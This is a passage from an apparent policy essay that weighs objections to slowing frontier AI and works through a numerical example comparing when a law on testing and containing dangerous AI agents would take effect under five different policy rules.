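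This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A follower could still steal a model's weights, and nobody has observed how a follower responds when a leader deliberately slows down. The full plan also needs China's consent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regime with China its linchpin, but TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic".

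In the scenario, the American government agrees to the deal only after several alarming demonstrations of what AI can do. The plan therefore relies on the kind of wake-up call that Leicht warns against, although it is also the kind of detailed policy he recommends preparing beforehand.

#### Enforcement

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no existing US statute mentions limits on training runs or on how companies use their computing power. An agency can't use powers Congress hasn't given it, and a new law would take longer than the forecasts allow. So a policy meant to give slow institutions more time would first have to get through Congress, which is itself slow. Voluntary pacing avoids Congress but depends on companies that compete with each other.

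In passages of his second essay that thezvi quotes, Amodei hopes that competition can help through a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is feasible and others then adopt it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies often become interested in that practice. thezvi replies that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence to stay influential, which makes its rivals race too, and that a company could set an example from second place.

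#### Delayed benefits

Slowing AI also delays its benefits, including the cures that count for so much in Bostrom's model. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people need to avoid the risks if they want the abundance. Rodriguez and Cox describe economic growth in the slowed-down scenario as "roughly doubling every year", with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. If the scenario is right, slower progress would still feel extremely fast. But these figures come from the group's own scenario, so they will reassure only people who already expect AI to be that powerful. Someone who expects modest benefits from AI would expect a slowdown to take away much of them.

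### One case under all five rules

Suppose a government worries about AI agents that could shut down hospital networks without human help. This capability doubles every four months and is now at 1% of the harmful level, which it will reach in month 26.6. A reliable test detects the danger at 10% of the harmful level, in month 13.3. A law on testing and containment takes 18 months from decision to effect, so the government must decide by month 8.6 for the law to take effect in time.

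Suppose also that 12 of those 18 months go to tasks the government could do beforehand, such as hiring inspectors and drafting the rules. Under the pacing rule, the government starts work today on tools that take 18 months to set up and then lengthen the doubling time to eight months. It starts work on the law after the test. The last column of the table shows what happens if growth instead stops permanently at 5% of the harmful level.

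| Rule | Law in force | Compared with the danger | If growth stops at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the trend | Month 18 | 8.6 months early | A needless law |
| Wait for actual harm | Month 44.6 | 18 months late | No law, and nothing lost |
| Trigger, response not prepared | Month 31.3 | 4.7 months late | No law |
| Trigger, response prepared | Month 19.3 | 7.3 months early | Some wasted preparation |
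| Build capacity, decide after the test | Month 19.3 plus the time spent deciding | In time if the decision takes under 7.3 months | Some wasted preparation |
| Slow the growth | Month 31.3 | 3.9 months early, because the danger moves to month 35.2 | Unneeded pacing tools |

Acting on the trend works here because the government has estimated the harmful level correctly. If the true level is a tenth of the government's estimate, capability becomes harmful in month 13.3, and even a law begun today takes effect 4.7 months too late. If capability doubles every seven months instead of every four, the same law takes effect 28.5 months before it is needed, which gives its opponents more than two years to call it a mistake and perhaps repeal it.

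When a government waits for actual harm before starting on a law, capability is almost 23 times the harmful level by the time the law is in place. If hospitals improve their defences enough to double the harmful level, the danger arrives four months later, but the first harm also comes four months later, and so the law does too. The gap remains 18 months, though better defences might limit the damage during it. Resilience helps much more if the government accepts the test result as evidence and starts then. The law would be only 4.7 months late, and defences that raise the harmful level 2.3-fold would close the gap.

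The trigger with a prepared response leaves 7.3 months to spare, but two ordinary testing faults can use up that time. If the test runs only every four months and detects only half of the real capability, the result can come eight months late, and the law then takes effect three weeks after the danger arrives. A company causes the same eight-month delay if it quadruples its threshold when the trigger becomes inconvenient.

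With capacity alone, the government has 7.3 months after the test to debate whether to act. If the debate takes a year, the law comes into force in month 31.3, as late as it would have without any preparation. The only difference from the prepared trigger is that the decision is still open. This lets the government avoid acting on a misleading test, but it is dangerous if the test is accurate.

Pacing works only if the government starts work on the tools today, well before the test. If it waits for the test result, the tools won't be ready until month 31.3, after the danger has arrived. With the tools ready, a five-month pause after the test would also leave enough time to put the law in place. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 is less than a third of that length.

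A foreign developer, which the new law doesn't bind, could still reach the harmful level before the slowed leader does. If it is seven months behind and keeps doubling its capability every four months, it gets there in month 33.6. If ChinaTalk is right that followers depend heavily on the leader's work, the foreign developer would slow down too and get there later.
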